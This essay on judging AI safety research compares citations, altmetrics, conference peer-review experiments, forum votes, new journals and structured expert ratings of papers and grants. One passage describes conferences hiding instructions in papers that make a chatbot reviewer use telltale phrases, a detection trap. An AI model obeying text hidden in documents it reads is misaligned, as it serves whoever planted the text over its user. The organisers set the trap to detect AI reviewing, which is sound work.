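Real counts vary more than this, because papers of the same quality get different exposure. One gets into a popular newsletter, and another comes out in the week of a big model release. To include this kind of luck, suppose that each paper's expected count is itself random, with an exponential distribution whose mean is four for the better paper and two for the worse one. The better paper now has more citations with probability 4/7, or 57 per cent, and fewer with probability 2/7.

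Waiting removes the first kind of luck but not necessarily the second. Under the simple Poisson model, the better paper would be ahead about 96 per cent of the time after five years at the same rates. If luck in exposure lasts, its chance of being ahead rises only from 57 to 65 per cent and never exceeds two-thirds, however long the judge waits.

Both calculations assume that papers start collecting citations as soon as they are published. A paper that opens up a new topic may get few citations until other people start working on that topic, whereas a paper on a crowded topic has potential citers from the start. Judging papers by early citation counts will therefore tend to favour those on crowded topics.

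### Votes, bookmarks and downloads

Other signs of attention appear sooner than citations. HEFCE compared several of them with the panels' grades, and the table shows the correlations for the oldest and newest work in the exercise.

| Measure | Work from 2008 | Work from 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Citations on Google Scholar | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Influence of the journal (SCImago rank) | 0.37 | 0.18 |
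| Bookmarks in Mendeley, a reference manager | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Tweets | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Downloads from ScienceDirect | 0.03 | −0.04 |

Citations did so badly for the newest work that bookmarks did slightly better and tweets did about as well. HEFCE also did not cut off the tweets and Google Scholar citations at the date of the exercise, so both had the benefit of hindsight. *Do altmetric scores reflect article quality?* (2023), a later study of UK articles, found that Mendeley reader counts were the best of these newer measures in most subjects, though still weaker than citations. Tweet counts had a correlation above 0.3 with quality scores in eight subjects.

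Votes on the Alignment Forum are a similar measure. They come from people who know the field, so they are probably more informative than tweets, but a vote takes only one click, and well-known authors have more readers who might vote. HEFCE warns that if tweets counted towards an assessment, it would be hard to separate genuine interest from publicity by authors and their universities. Forum votes would have the same problem if a funder started basing grants on them.

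### Who is there to cite a safety paper?

Much AI safety work appears as forum posts, which citation databases mostly leave out, so an idea about alignment can be developed across a dozen linked posts without receiving a citation in these databases. Even conventional computer science is poorly covered. In *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review* (2018), Traag and Waltman could find only 61 per cent of the computer science outputs from the UK's 2014 research assessment exercise in Web of Science, a major citation database, compared with 95 per cent in physics. HEFCE found that outputs with missing data differed in quality from the rest, so a funder shouldn't treat a missing count as either a zero or an average.

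The group of people who might cite a technical safety paper is also small. According to *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, the field had the equivalent of about 620 full-time technical staff in 2025. If one team publishes twelve papers in a year and each cites the same earlier paper by that team, the earlier paper gets twelve citations from the team alone, which is three times the expected total for the better paper in the Poisson example.

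Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how closed the field is. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics (the study of present harms such as bias) from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these 6,442, 2,874 were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics, and 609 mixed. About 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one of the two communities. Of safety researchers' collaborations, 73.5 per cent were with other safety specialists.

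These figures describe who writes papers together, and people may cite more widely than they collaborate. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship partly because they consider citations a noisy sign of how a community receives a paper. They also left out preprints and dropped everyone with only one paper in the collection, which removed 16,126 of 20,690 authors, many of whom must have been newcomers.

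A newcomer's citations may partly reflect who their coauthors are. *A two-stage model for factors influencing citation counts* (2025) reports that across many disciplines, papers generally get more citations when they have more authors and when they appear in journals with higher impact factors. If researchers also prefer to cite people they have heard of, a famous mentor's name will attract citations regardless of what the newcomer contributed.

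Safety papers that help people build more capable systems can draw citations from all of AI research, a far larger field than safety. *The state of global AI research*, by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a research-data project at Georgetown University, put safety at 2 per cent of all AI research, using data to 2022. At that share, 100,000 new AI papers would include 2,000 on safety. If one in a hundred of those 2,000 cited a paper that matters only to safety researchers, that paper would get 20 citations. A safety paper on a technique that makes models more useful would get 100 if only one in a thousand of all the AI papers cited it.

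The second paper may also be more valuable, but its citations can't show that. If the technique did more harm than good, as RLHF may have done, many of the 100 citations record uses that added to the harm.

Topics within AI differ in size too. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025), which found only a weak overlap between citations and review scores at machine-learning conferences, warns that a topic's popularity can change citation counts regardless of quality. The usual remedy is to compare a paper with others from the same field and year. For a paper with c citations, Thelwall and colleagues calculate

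adjusted score = ln(1 + c) / (average of ln(1 + c) in that field and year)

One citation score divides ln(1 + citations) for a paper by the average of that value for papers on the same topic from the same year. If the average is 1.15 in a small topic and 2.30 in a large one, a paper with 9 citations in the small topic and a paper with 99 in the large one both score about 2. The year matters because the number of papers that could cite a given paper changes over time. ETO reports that AI safety research grew by 315 per cent between 2017 and 2022, so there were about four times as many new safety papers in 2022 as in 2017.

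To make this adjustment for AI safety, someone must decide which papers belong to the field. ETO's *AI safety* page counts 646 articles from 2019 to 2024 with an author at Carnegie Mellon University. That is more than a fifth of the number of purely safety papers that Roytburg and Miller found from all institutions over roughly the same period. ETO draws on many more publications than their twelve conferences, and it has its own definition of safety research. According to ETO's *How we define AI safety tools*, work on making AI more accurate or efficient in general probably doesn't count. A paper's citations could therefore be above average under one definition of the field and below average under another.

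Some of a safety paper's most important readers never cite anything. An AI company may change how it tests models after its staff read a paper, and a government official may use a paper to draft a rule. Policy documents sometimes list their sources, and Gothenburg University Library's *Measuring research impact* describes Overton, a database that links such documents to the research they cite. But Overton can't show whether a paper influenced a decision that a company made in an internal meeting.

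### Judging many papers at once

Citation counts are cheap to collect and public, so anyone can look one up in a minute or check a count that somebody else has reported. Expert assessment takes much more money and time. The UK's 2014 national research assessment cost an estimated £240 million to administer, and in the 2021 assessment each assessor had about 370 outputs to score in roughly a year.

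A single evaluator also can't easily bias a citation count, because it adds up the choices of many authors. HEFCE found that women's work in computer science was less likely to get four stars from assessors than men's work with the same scores on citations and similar measures. In economics and social work, early-career researchers were at the same disadvantage relative to established ones. The assessors may have been prejudiced, or they may have seen real differences that the other measures missed. Either way, the comparison is a reason to look into the grades.

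Citations also become more informative when judges average them over many papers. If two groups each publish ten papers like the ones in the Poisson example, the better group will have more total citations after a year about 99 per cent of the time. This falls to about 90 per cent if luck also affects each paper's exposure, assuming that luck is independent between papers.

Traag and Waltman found this effect in the UK's 2014 results. They compared each university's share of four-star outputs in a subject with its share of papers among the top 10 per cent by citations. The correlation was above 0.8 in five subjects, including physics and clinical medicine, but only 0.39 in mathematics. They also simulated the panels grading everything again with fresh errors. In physics, citations agreed with the real grades about as well as the simulated grades did. But universities submitted 157 physics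 outputs each on average, far more than a small training programme produces in a year.

In mathematics, the correlation between universities' four-star and highly cited papers rises to 0.96 when it is calculated from total numbers instead of shares, mostly because large departments have more of both. Traag and Waltman show that two unrelated measures can reach a correlation of 0.7 to 0.8 once both are multiplied by the size of the institution. When a programme advertises its total citations to funders, the figure may mainly reflect how many people it has trained.

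Averaging citations across a group's papers doesn't remove an error that all of them share. ETO gives an average of 90.3 citations for Carnegie Mellon's safety articles and 56.5 for Tsinghua University's 588. Both groups are large enough that luck with a typical paper should matter little, although a few extremely popular papers can still raise an average. But one university's articles may be older, on more popular topics, or more useful to people building AI products. A funder comparing two training programmes has the same problem. If one programme's fellows work on techniques that AI companies can sell and the other's work on theory, the first will probably average more citations per paper, even if the theory does more to reduce the risk.

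## How much does passing peer review show?

In peer review, a conference or journal asks other researchers to read a whole paper before it decides whether to publish, whereas authors can cite a paper after reading only its title. The decision usually comes within months, so it is often the first outside judgement of a newcomer's work. Most experimental safety research is in machine learning, where conferences count for more than journals. Three of the main conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR.

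### How a conference reviews a paper

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe how NeurIPS reviewed papers in 2021. Authors submitted papers anonymously, so that reviewers wouldn't know whose work they were judging. The organisers assigned each paper to an area chair, who oversaw its review, and nearly always to at least three volunteer reviewers. Each reviewer wrote a report, scored the paper from 1 to 10 and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The authors had a week to reply, and then the reviewers discussed the paper. The area chair recommended accepting or rejecting it, a senior area chair checked that different area chairs were applying similar standards, and the programme chairs made the final decision. The process took four months, and the conference accepted 2,334 of 9,122 submissions. In *Refining the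 Review Cycle* (2026), NeurIPS announced a trial in which area chairs also write a first summary of the reviews before the authors reply.

NeurIPS reviewers don't have to check everything in a paper. On the 2021 review form, they could rate themselves "fairly confident" (3 out of 5) without having carefully checked the mathematics. Under the 2026 guidelines, reviewers of theoretical papers are asked to examine the core arguments but aren't expected to verify every line.

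The 2026 guidelines list four criteria. Quality mostly means that the methods are appropriate and the evidence supports the claims. Clarity covers the writing, and originality covers what is new. Significance is the closest to value, because it covers whether other people are likely to use or build on the work. But a technique that makes models more capable could score highly on significance, and none of the criteria covers whether a paper makes a catastrophe less likely. The 2021 form included a question about whether authors had adequately addressed possible harms to society, but a paper can discuss its possible harms thoroughly without doing any good.

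### Two committees read the same papers

NeurIPS has twice tested how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. In 2014 the programme chairs sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the results in detail. The 2021 chairs ran a larger version and didn't tell the committees which papers had a second set of reviewers.

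| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the experiment | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Neither accepted, or the authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Share of rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

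With different reviewers, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected. The 2014 figure is uncertain because it depends on only about 40 acceptances per committee. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would have confirmed between 38 and 62 per cent of acceptances. The 2021 result is firmer, and suggests that decisions had become no more random even though submissions had grown more than fivefold. Review at other conferences may be about as noisy. *The Review Lottery* (2026), which estimates the noise in reviews at ICLR, simulated pairs of three-reviewer committees and found about the same rate of disagreement for 2021 as the NeurIPS experiment.

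To find out where the disagreement came from, Cortes and Lawrence split each reviewer's score into three parts:

score = quality on which reviewers agree + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's own opinion of this paper

They estimated from about 6,000 scores that agreed quality had a variance of 1.28, leniency 0.24 and personal opinion 1.27. The organisers can correct for leniency by comparing the scores a reviewer gives to different papers. About half of the remaining variation is personal opinion that the paper's other reviewers don't share.

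Averaging several reviewers' scores helps, but the two committees' averages still correlated at only 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021. If the committees' errors are independent, each committee's average has a correlation of no more than about 0.75 with the quality they are both trying to measure. If scores follow a bell curve and each committee accepts the top quarter, a correlation of 0.55 between committees means that one would reject about half of the papers the other accepts.

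Authors can't settle a paper's quality either. In a survey at the 2021 conference, co-authors who had written several papers together disagreed about a third of the time on which was better.

### Why disagreement is greatest near the cutoff

Suppose any committee would accept a given paper with probability p. Two independent committees then disagree about it with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 50 per cent for a paper with an even chance of acceptance, but less than 10 per cent for one with a 5 per cent chance. The table applies this formula to a conference with 1,000 submissions. The numbers are invented, but the results are close to the real ones.

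| Paper | Submitted | Chance of acceptance | Accepted by one committee | Committees disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 90% | 90 | 18 |
| Borderline | 300 | 40% | 120 | 144 |
| Weak | 600 | 5% | 30 | 57 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 240 | 219 |

Two committees reviewing the same papers disagree on 22 per cent of them, and the second would reject 46 per cent of the papers the first accepts. But two-thirds of the disagreements are about borderline papers, and a committee accepts a strong paper nine times out of ten.

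Beygelzimer and colleagues found evidence of this pattern at the real conference. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that could easily have gone the other way. Excluding the disagreements that these marks explained reduced the rate of disagreement between committees from 23 to 16 per cent. When the organisers later showed area chairs the other committee's reviews, 48 per cent of those who responded said that the paper was borderline and that there was no real disagreement.

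Some of the other disagreements were more serious. In 24 cases both committees were unanimous but reached opposite conclusions. Sometimes one committee noticed a wrong proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. The organisers rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because they considered each fatally flawed. In normal years only one committee reviews each paper, so there would have been no second chance to spot the problem.

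A more selective conference would not have been more reliable. NeurIPS selects a few accepted papers for talks or other special attention. In 2021, one committee chose 29 and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. The differences between very good papers may be small compared with the noise in the scores, and the chairs also considered how many people a paper would interest. A funder should therefore be cautious about treating a conference talk as proof that a paper is much better than one presented as a poster.

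### Did papers with higher scores have more influence?

Seven years after the first experiment, Cortes and Lawrence looked up the citations of all 414 papers that NeurIPS had accepted in 2014. The correlation between a paper's average score and the logarithm of its citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, and among those the correlation was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

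The first result is partly because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a correlation is hard to detect over such a narrow range. Citations are also a weak proxy for quality. Still, the scores barely helped predict which accepted papers other researchers would use, and the most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

Reviewers in 2014 also answered a question about whether a paper could have a major impact, which was the closest of their questions to what a funder cares about. Their answers correlated with accepted papers' citations at 0.16. The two committees' answers correlated with each other at only 0.27, about half the figure for overall scores.

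Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor of citations, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clearly written papers make reviewers more confident and are easier for other researchers to use. Language models can now polish almost anyone's prose, so clear writing is probably a weaker sign of clear thinking than it was in 2014.

Reviewers do find false proofs and bad methods, though unreliably, and authors can correct some of these mistakes before anyone relies on the paper, so the experiments don't show that review is useless. Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove that decisions were right. Cortes and Lawrence argue that if reviewers are going to make mistakes, it may be better for them to make different ones, so that no type of paper is always rejected. A noisy process at least gives a newcomer with an unusual idea some chance of drawing sympathetic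 reviewers.

### More papers, and machines that write and review them

Both experiments took place before chatbots were widely used. NeurIPS submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*, and ICML received more than 24,000 in 2026. Organisers have had to recruit many more reviewers, which makes it harder to assign each paper to reviewers who know its subject.

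The Decoder also reports that GPTZero, a company that detects machine-written text, checked 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025 and found at least 100 invented references in 51 of them. One reference listed its authors as "John Doe and Jane Smith". GPTZero was advertising a tool for checking references, and about 99 per cent of the papers it checked had no confirmed fakes. A fake reference doesn't prove that a paper's results are wrong. But at least three reviewers had read each of these papers, and a reference that doesn't exist is much easier to catch than a subtle mistake in an experiment.

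AI writes some reviews too. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports an estimate that AI probably wrote 21 per cent of the reviews at one AI conference in 2025. ICML expects authors to review other people's submissions, and in 2026 the organisers hid instructions in the papers that would make a chatbot use telltale phrases. They caught about 2 per cent of authors breaking a ban on AI reviewing, and rejected those authors' papers. A newcomer could have had a good paper rejected because a co-author broke the ban.

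*A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (The Scientist, 2026) describes a similar trap that NeurIPS set that year. One reviewer, Sören Auer, found the hidden text and at first rejected the paper because he thought its authors were trying to manipulate AI reviewers. He withdrew the objection after finding the same kind of text in a second paper. The organisers told reviewers who contacted them not to penalise the authors, but couldn't reach anyone who rejected a paper without asking.

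ICML also ran a randomised experiment, which Dudík (2026) reports in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. It banned some reviewers from using language models and allowed others to use them for limited help. The policy made almost no difference to scores or decisions, although reviews were 5.5 to 7 per cent longer where some help was allowed. In an anonymous survey, 22.5 per cent of the reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model anyway, and 36.5 per cent of those under the looser policy admitted to at least one use that it prohibited. Because so many reviewers broke the rules, the experiment compares two policies and can't show how a fully machine-written review compares with a human one. The survey also had only 1,486 responses from a conference with 17,000 reviewers, and reviewers who broke the rules may be less likely to answer.

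### Why much safety research went elsewhere

Many ideas in AI safety reached other researchers without peer review. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) observed that alignment researchers exchanged new ideas in many formats besides papers because this was faster. The Alignment Forum opened in October 2018, replacing a smaller site from around 2015. Its founders wanted to give leading researchers somewhere to discuss cutting-edge ideas and newcomers a way into the field. They thought that in an earlier era they might have started a conference or a journal.

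Researchers also had reasons besides speed to post their work online. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new journal that hopes to attract this work, argue that machine-learning conferences put too much weight on short-term improvements in capability and often have no place for research outside conventional computer science. Traditional journals will publish mathematics or philosophy, but they are slow, and their editors often don't know the problems alignment researchers are trying to solve. The founders have an interest in finding fault with existing venues, but it is easy to see why someone with a half-developed argument about superintelligence would post it online instead of waiting months for reviewers who had never thought about the question.

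Anyone can read the comments on a forum post and see whether the author answered them well. The Alignment Journal's founders accept that a few posts receive very careful criticism, but say most get little expert attention unless they are extremely popular. A newcomer's post may have no comments because it is wrong, because it is obviously right, or because nobody important saw it, so a lack of comments is much less informative than a rejection letter with three reviewer reports.

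LessWrong, a larger site that shares many of its posts with the Alignment Forum, tries to correct for early popularity with its yearly LessWrong Review. Every winter since 2019, users have nominated posts from the previous calendar year, written reviews of them and voted on which were the most valuable. The delay gives people time to notice that an argument has failed or that they keep using an idea. But a year is far too short to learn whether the idea made advanced AI safer, and most voters belong to the community that made the posts popular. A good post that hardly anyone read is unlikely to be nominated.

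### A journal for alignment research

The Alignment Journal doesn't yet have a record of published papers that could show how good its editorial judgement is. It has appointed eight senior editors and begun inviting selected authors to submit papers, and it plans to open submissions to everyone from October 2026. Most of its first-year money came from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, with extra support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so it is funded by organisations that need help judging research.

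Like a conference, the journal requires work to be correct and to provide some insight. It also has a criterion called value, which means that a paper should be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. This is a demanding standard for usefulness to other researchers, but it isn't a judgement about risk.

The journal's editors want claims that would still matter without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. They will usually reject new benchmarks without review, along with papers that report findings about a model's internals but make no formal claim about what such findings can establish. A paper on the newcomer's lie-detecting probe would probably be rejected without review too. Rejection by this journal may therefore show only that a project was empirical. An unknown author also loses some protection, because the journal requires a public version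 of each paper that names its authors, and reviewers can find it.

The founders tentatively plan to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper, with more for careful and fast work. Researchers will be able to volunteer to review papers that interest them. For every accepted paper, one reviewer will also write a "reviewer abstract" that describes the paper's strengths and weaknesses for potential readers.

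The journal's founders tried both paid review and reviewer abstracts for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference. Reviewers could earn $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for the abstract, which came to about $850 per paper. One accepted paper proved that certain very wide neural networks behave almost like random functions before training. Its reviewer called this a "fairly straightforward extension of known results" but thought it useful. Another paper modelled how general abilities might suddenly appear as AI models grow. Its reviewer explained that the model left out the training process and that nobody knew which values of its parameters were realistic. A funder could learn much more from either abstract than from the paper's acceptance, although the founders chose these examples to promote the idea.

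The Unjournal also publishes reviews, but it doesn't accept or reject papers. It commissions experts to assess research that is already available and to rank it against other serious work in the same area (Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang, 2025, *Public Research Evaluation*). It focuses on economics and social science, but has evaluated at least one AI safety paper, a 2023 survey of experts on what companies developing human-level AI should do to make it safe. *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (Reinstein and Pacchiardi, 2025) reports that both evaluators rated the paper highly, but worried about which experts had answered and how the paper interpreted the results. The second evaluation involved a minor conflict of interest, which Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025) disclose in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*.

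That survey was about governance. In April 2026 the organisation asked its team whether to cover more technical safety research, and notes from The Unjournal (2026) refer to a consensus against this. If no venue has reviewed a technical paper, a funder who wants an expert opinion on it may have to commission one.

### What can an assessor learn from a first acceptance?

Acceptance is useful evidence, mostly because an accepted paper is unlikely to be weak. In the invented conference above, one in ten submissions was strong and six in ten were weak. Of the 240 accepted papers, 90 were strong and 30 were weak. An assessor who knows only that a paper was accepted should therefore raise the chance that it is strong from 10 to 37.5 per cent, and lower the chance that it is weak from 60 to 12.5 per cent.

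A rejection is harder to interpret. Only 10 of the 760 rejected papers were strong, but 180 were borderline, and these were just as good as half of the accepted papers. If two newcomers each submit a borderline paper, there is a 48 per cent chance that exactly one gets in, and an employer who hires that person over the other because of it has chosen by luck. For this reason, Cortes and Lawrence warn against judging early-career researchers by how many papers they have at top conferences, since one or two submissions are too few for luck to average out.

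Acceptance also depends on persistence. If authors submit the same paper to three equally selective conferences in turn, and the decisions are independent, a borderline paper has a 78 per cent chance of getting in somewhere and a weak one has a 14 per cent chance. A CV lists the acceptance but not any earlier rejections. Authors can improve a paper between attempts, so a late acceptance may be deserved, but it is weaker evidence than acceptance on the first attempt. Newcomers who need a job six months after finishing a training programme may have time for only one attempt.

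Acceptance at a workshop is even weaker evidence. Workshops are small meetings attached to a conference, and newcomers often present their first results there. NeurIPS (2026) chose 102 workshops from 454 valid proposals, but the competition was among would-be organisers. Each workshop then runs its own call for papers and sets its own standard. The conference's reviewing guidelines describe workshop submissions as work in which ideas may be "only partially supported or in progress". An assessor can conclude that the newcomer finished a write-up and that at least one organiser thought it worth discussing. To learn more, they would have to ask how many papers the workshop rejected and whether anyone reviewed the submissions carefully.

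NeurIPS publishes the reviews of papers accepted to its main conference, so an assessor can often see why a paper was accepted. One paper may have got in with three lukewarm scores from reviewers who admitted that they hadn't checked the details, while another may have convinced a sceptical expert who worked through the proof and asked for a further experiment. The two papers look the same on a CV, but an assessor can tell them apart by reading the reviews, which takes about half an hour.

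## How far do expert ratings agree, and are they right?

Conference reviewers judge whether a paper is correct, clear and original. A funder who wants to know what research is worth can ask experts directly for a numerical estimate. Two small experiments and one unusually thorough grant investigation give some idea of how well this works.

### Fifteen documents, two at a time

In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022), Nuño Sempere asked six researchers from the effective altruism movement to value 15 documents. These ranged from a comment on an internet forum to "A Mathematical Theory of Communication", Claude Shannon's founding paper of information theory. Most of the documents were not about AI safety, and each researcher spent only one to two hours on the task.

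The researchers used an app that showed them two documents at a time, and estimated how many times as valuable the first was as the second. The app chose the pairs by merge sort, a standard sorting method that needs at most 45 of the 105 possible comparisons for 15 documents. With this method a researcher can't rank A above B, B above C and C above A, but the ratios they give can still contradict one another.

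Sempere measured every document against a paper on variants of Goodhart's law, whose value he set at 1. A rater's answers usually offered several routes from one document to another. Suppose a rater says that B is worth 25 times as much as A, while the same rater's other answers imply 3 × 2 × 10 = 60 times by one route and 5 × 4 = 20 times by another. Sempere took the geometric mean of the three figures:

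(60 × 20 × 25)^(1/3) ≈ 31

He combined the six researchers' values in the same way. The geometric mean suits ratios because it averages "ten times as valuable" and "a tenth as valuable" to 1, whereas the ordinary average is about 5.

The six researchers ranked the documents fairly similarly. One exception was a forum post by one of them, Linch Zhang, who rated it much higher than the others did. He gave another of his posts one of the lower ratings it received, so he wasn't simply favouring his own work.

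They disagreed far more about how much the documents differed in value. Fin Moorhouse rated the most valuable document about 126,000 times as valuable as the least valuable (5.1 orders of magnitude), while Gavin Leech put the ratio at about 4 trillion (12.6 orders of magnitude). The average was 7.6 orders of magnitude. In the comments, Leech defended such large ratios by comparing a short wiki entry with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He estimated that the entry had 100,000 times fewer readers, covered an issue at least 1,000 times less important and made 1,000 times fewer new points, which multiplies to a ratio of 100 billion. Each estimate is plausible, but if all three are ten times too large, the ratio is a thousand times too large.

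A funder choosing among projects that cost the same may only need to know how they rank. The funder also needs to know how valuable each project is if one costs as much as ten others, or if even the best might fall below the funding bar.

Some of the disagreement may have arisen because several participants weren't sure whether "value" meant total value, counterfactual value or Shapley value, which is a way of dividing the credit for something that several people produced together. But the raters also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin judged one document twice as valuable as a second, the second 100 times as valuable as a third, and the third twice as valuable as a fourth. That makes the first 2 × 100 × 2 = 400 times as valuable as the fourth, but when he compared those two directly, he put the ratio at 33. Leech paid particular attention to consistency and was generally more consistent,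 but one set of his comparisons implied a ratio of 10 between two documents and another set implied 50,000.

Sempere had planned to use the group's average as a unit of research value, then have forecasters predict how highly the group would rate new projects. After seeing the answers, he decided to improve the rating method first. He also guessed that funders' private judgements are about as inconsistent as these answers, which matters because he expected the six raters to influence several million dollars of grants.

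### Fitting one scale to inconsistent answers

Statisticians have a way of handling contradictory ratios. Finster and Carriere (1993), in *Statistical theory for the ratio model of paired comparisons*, included tests of raters' reliability and consistency, and the statistician Jonas Moss later wrote up a model for experiments like Sempere's. In its simplest form, a model of this kind assumes that

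log(stated ratio of A to B) = log(value of A) − log(value of B) + error

and looks for the values that make the squared errors as small as possible in total. Ryan Carey suggested the same calculation in a comment on Sempere's results.

This calculation, applied to Yagudin's four answers alone, makes the first document about 62 times as valuable as the fourth. The geometric mean of his two routes, 33 for the direct answer and 400 for the longer route, is 115. The calculation gives a lower figure because the longer route contains three judgements, each with its own error, so the direct answer gets three times as much weight. The calculation also measures his inconsistency, since the best fit requires changing each of his four answers by a factor of about 1.9.

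The model can't correct a mistake that a rater makes in every comparison, such as overrating anything mathematical. It also can't represent harmful research, because negative numbers have no logarithm. Sempere ran into this problem in his next experiment, where some raters thought a grant might have done harm, so his geometric means no longer made sense.

### Nine AI safety grants

*An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (2022) describes Sempere's second experiment. Six researchers, at least four of whom had taken part in the first, estimated the counterfactual value of nine Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) grants relative to one another. The grants were about four years old, so something was known about their results.

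This time the raters gave ranges. An answer of "1 to 10" meant they were 90 per cent sure the ratio lay between those numbers. They first compared grants in pairs, as before. Then they sorted the grants into categories, compared each grant with a reference grant in its category, and compared the reference grants with a year of work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

Often, a rater's two ranges for the same grant did not overlap, so at least one of them had to be wrong. If raters were right 90 per cent of the time with each method, that could happen for at most 20 per cent of grants. Sempere concluded that the ranges were generally too narrow, though he thought some raters may have been estimating a grant's expected value instead of the full range of possible outcomes.

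About a month later, the group discussed the grants for an hour and then estimated their values again. The new estimates mostly agreed, in that their ranges overlapped. The values of all nine grants were supposed to add up to about 100, and for one grant, all six ranges included 48 to 54. But one rater's range ran from 0.1 to 1,000, wide enough to overlap with almost anything, and another's started at −16, which allows for the possibility that the grant did harm.

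It's hard to tell how much the discussion contributed, partly because the method also changed. For the final estimates, Sempere asked people to divide about 100 points among the grants, which some found easier than comparing pairs. One of the six only read the notes of the discussion. Everyone had also received a briefing that included some of Sempere's own opinions, which could have made their answers more similar.

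Sempere treats the convergence as weak evidence of accuracy. He cites a theorem by the game theorist Robert Aumann, which implies that rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's estimates shouldn't keep disagreeing. But people also stop disagreeing when they defer to the most confident person in the room.

Many raters thought that one grant accounted for most of the value, and there were some grants that most of them considered nearly worthless. Before the discussion, one rater gave 71 per cent of the total value to a grant for research on the politics of AI at Oxford. These ratings fit the idea that the value of grants is heavy-tailed, but they show only that the raters believe it.

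### Open Philanthropy has MIRI's research reviewed

The raters in both experiments worked for a few hours. Open Philanthropy put in much more effort in 2016, when it was deciding how much to give the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that did mathematical research intended to make advanced AI safe. One staff member, Daniel Dewey, spent about 100 hours just trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

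Most of the research was about logical uncertainty, the problem of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that would take too long to work out. One reviewer gave the example of a digit of pi too far out for computers to calculate. In standard probability theory, the chance that this digit is 7 is either 0 or 1, because the digit is fixed, but a sensible bettor would say one in ten.

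MIRI chose five recent results that it considered among its best. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because it wanted to know the marginal value of another new researcher. Each of the first four results went to two of four technical advisers (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) for review. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Three of the papers received two outside reviews each, and the other received one because people with the right background were so hard to find. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed the fifth result, which was still confidential. Staff and advisers then met for a day to discuss the written reviews.

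*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016), by MIRI's director Nate Soares, includes an email explaining that the outside academics and the advisers had different jobs. The academics judged whether the arguments were reasonable, how new and difficult the results were, and whether they improved our understanding of reasoning with limited computing power. The advisers judged how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda, and whether more results like them would reduce the risk from AI. Open Philanthropy therefore assessed soundness and value separately, using the people best placed to judge each.

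Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on this agenda, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. It was less sure of the second conclusion, and some advisers thought versions of the research could be very valuable. Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers thought all of it together was about what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

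The advisers also agreed strongly that MIRI's work was especially unlikely to help if people built transformative AI within 20 years using deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Developers have since built their most capable systems this way, so the scenario was worth considering, but this doesn't show whether the advisers were right about how useful the work would be in it.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

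*Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (Open Philanthropy, 2016) contains most of the reviews of the three papers. One paper was about making predictions when the correct answers arrive after longer and longer delays. One outside reviewer thought an expert could reproduce its results in a couple of weeks and would need a month or two to write up a correct proof, while the other thought any competent graduate student could do it in a day or two. The first reviewer listed nine earlier works on learning with delays, some of which were missing from the paper or misdescribed in it, but the second thought the problem was so new that there was no earlier work to build on.

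Both reviewers doubted the proofs. The first explained in detail why a central step failed, but suspected that the authors could repair it with considerable effort. Soares had expected nobody to call the result incorrect, and MIRI published a list of corrections the same year. Specialist review was clearly useful for checking soundness.

Another paper showed how a program that checks proofs could reason about programs like itself. Its outside reviewer was impressed, and estimated that only about 20 people in the world could start such a project immediately. The two advisers who reviewed it didn't feel qualified to judge the technical work, and both doubted that practical AI systems would run into the problem it addressed. Yet one called it about as promising as other safety research, and the other less promising than usual. The first adviser thought that most safety research rests on speculative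 assumptions, so this paper's doubtful relevance was not unusual.

The paper with the most admired technique therefore scored no better than average on value. If Open Philanthropy had asked each reviewer for a single score, it might have mistaken their answers to different questions for ordinary disagreement between experts.

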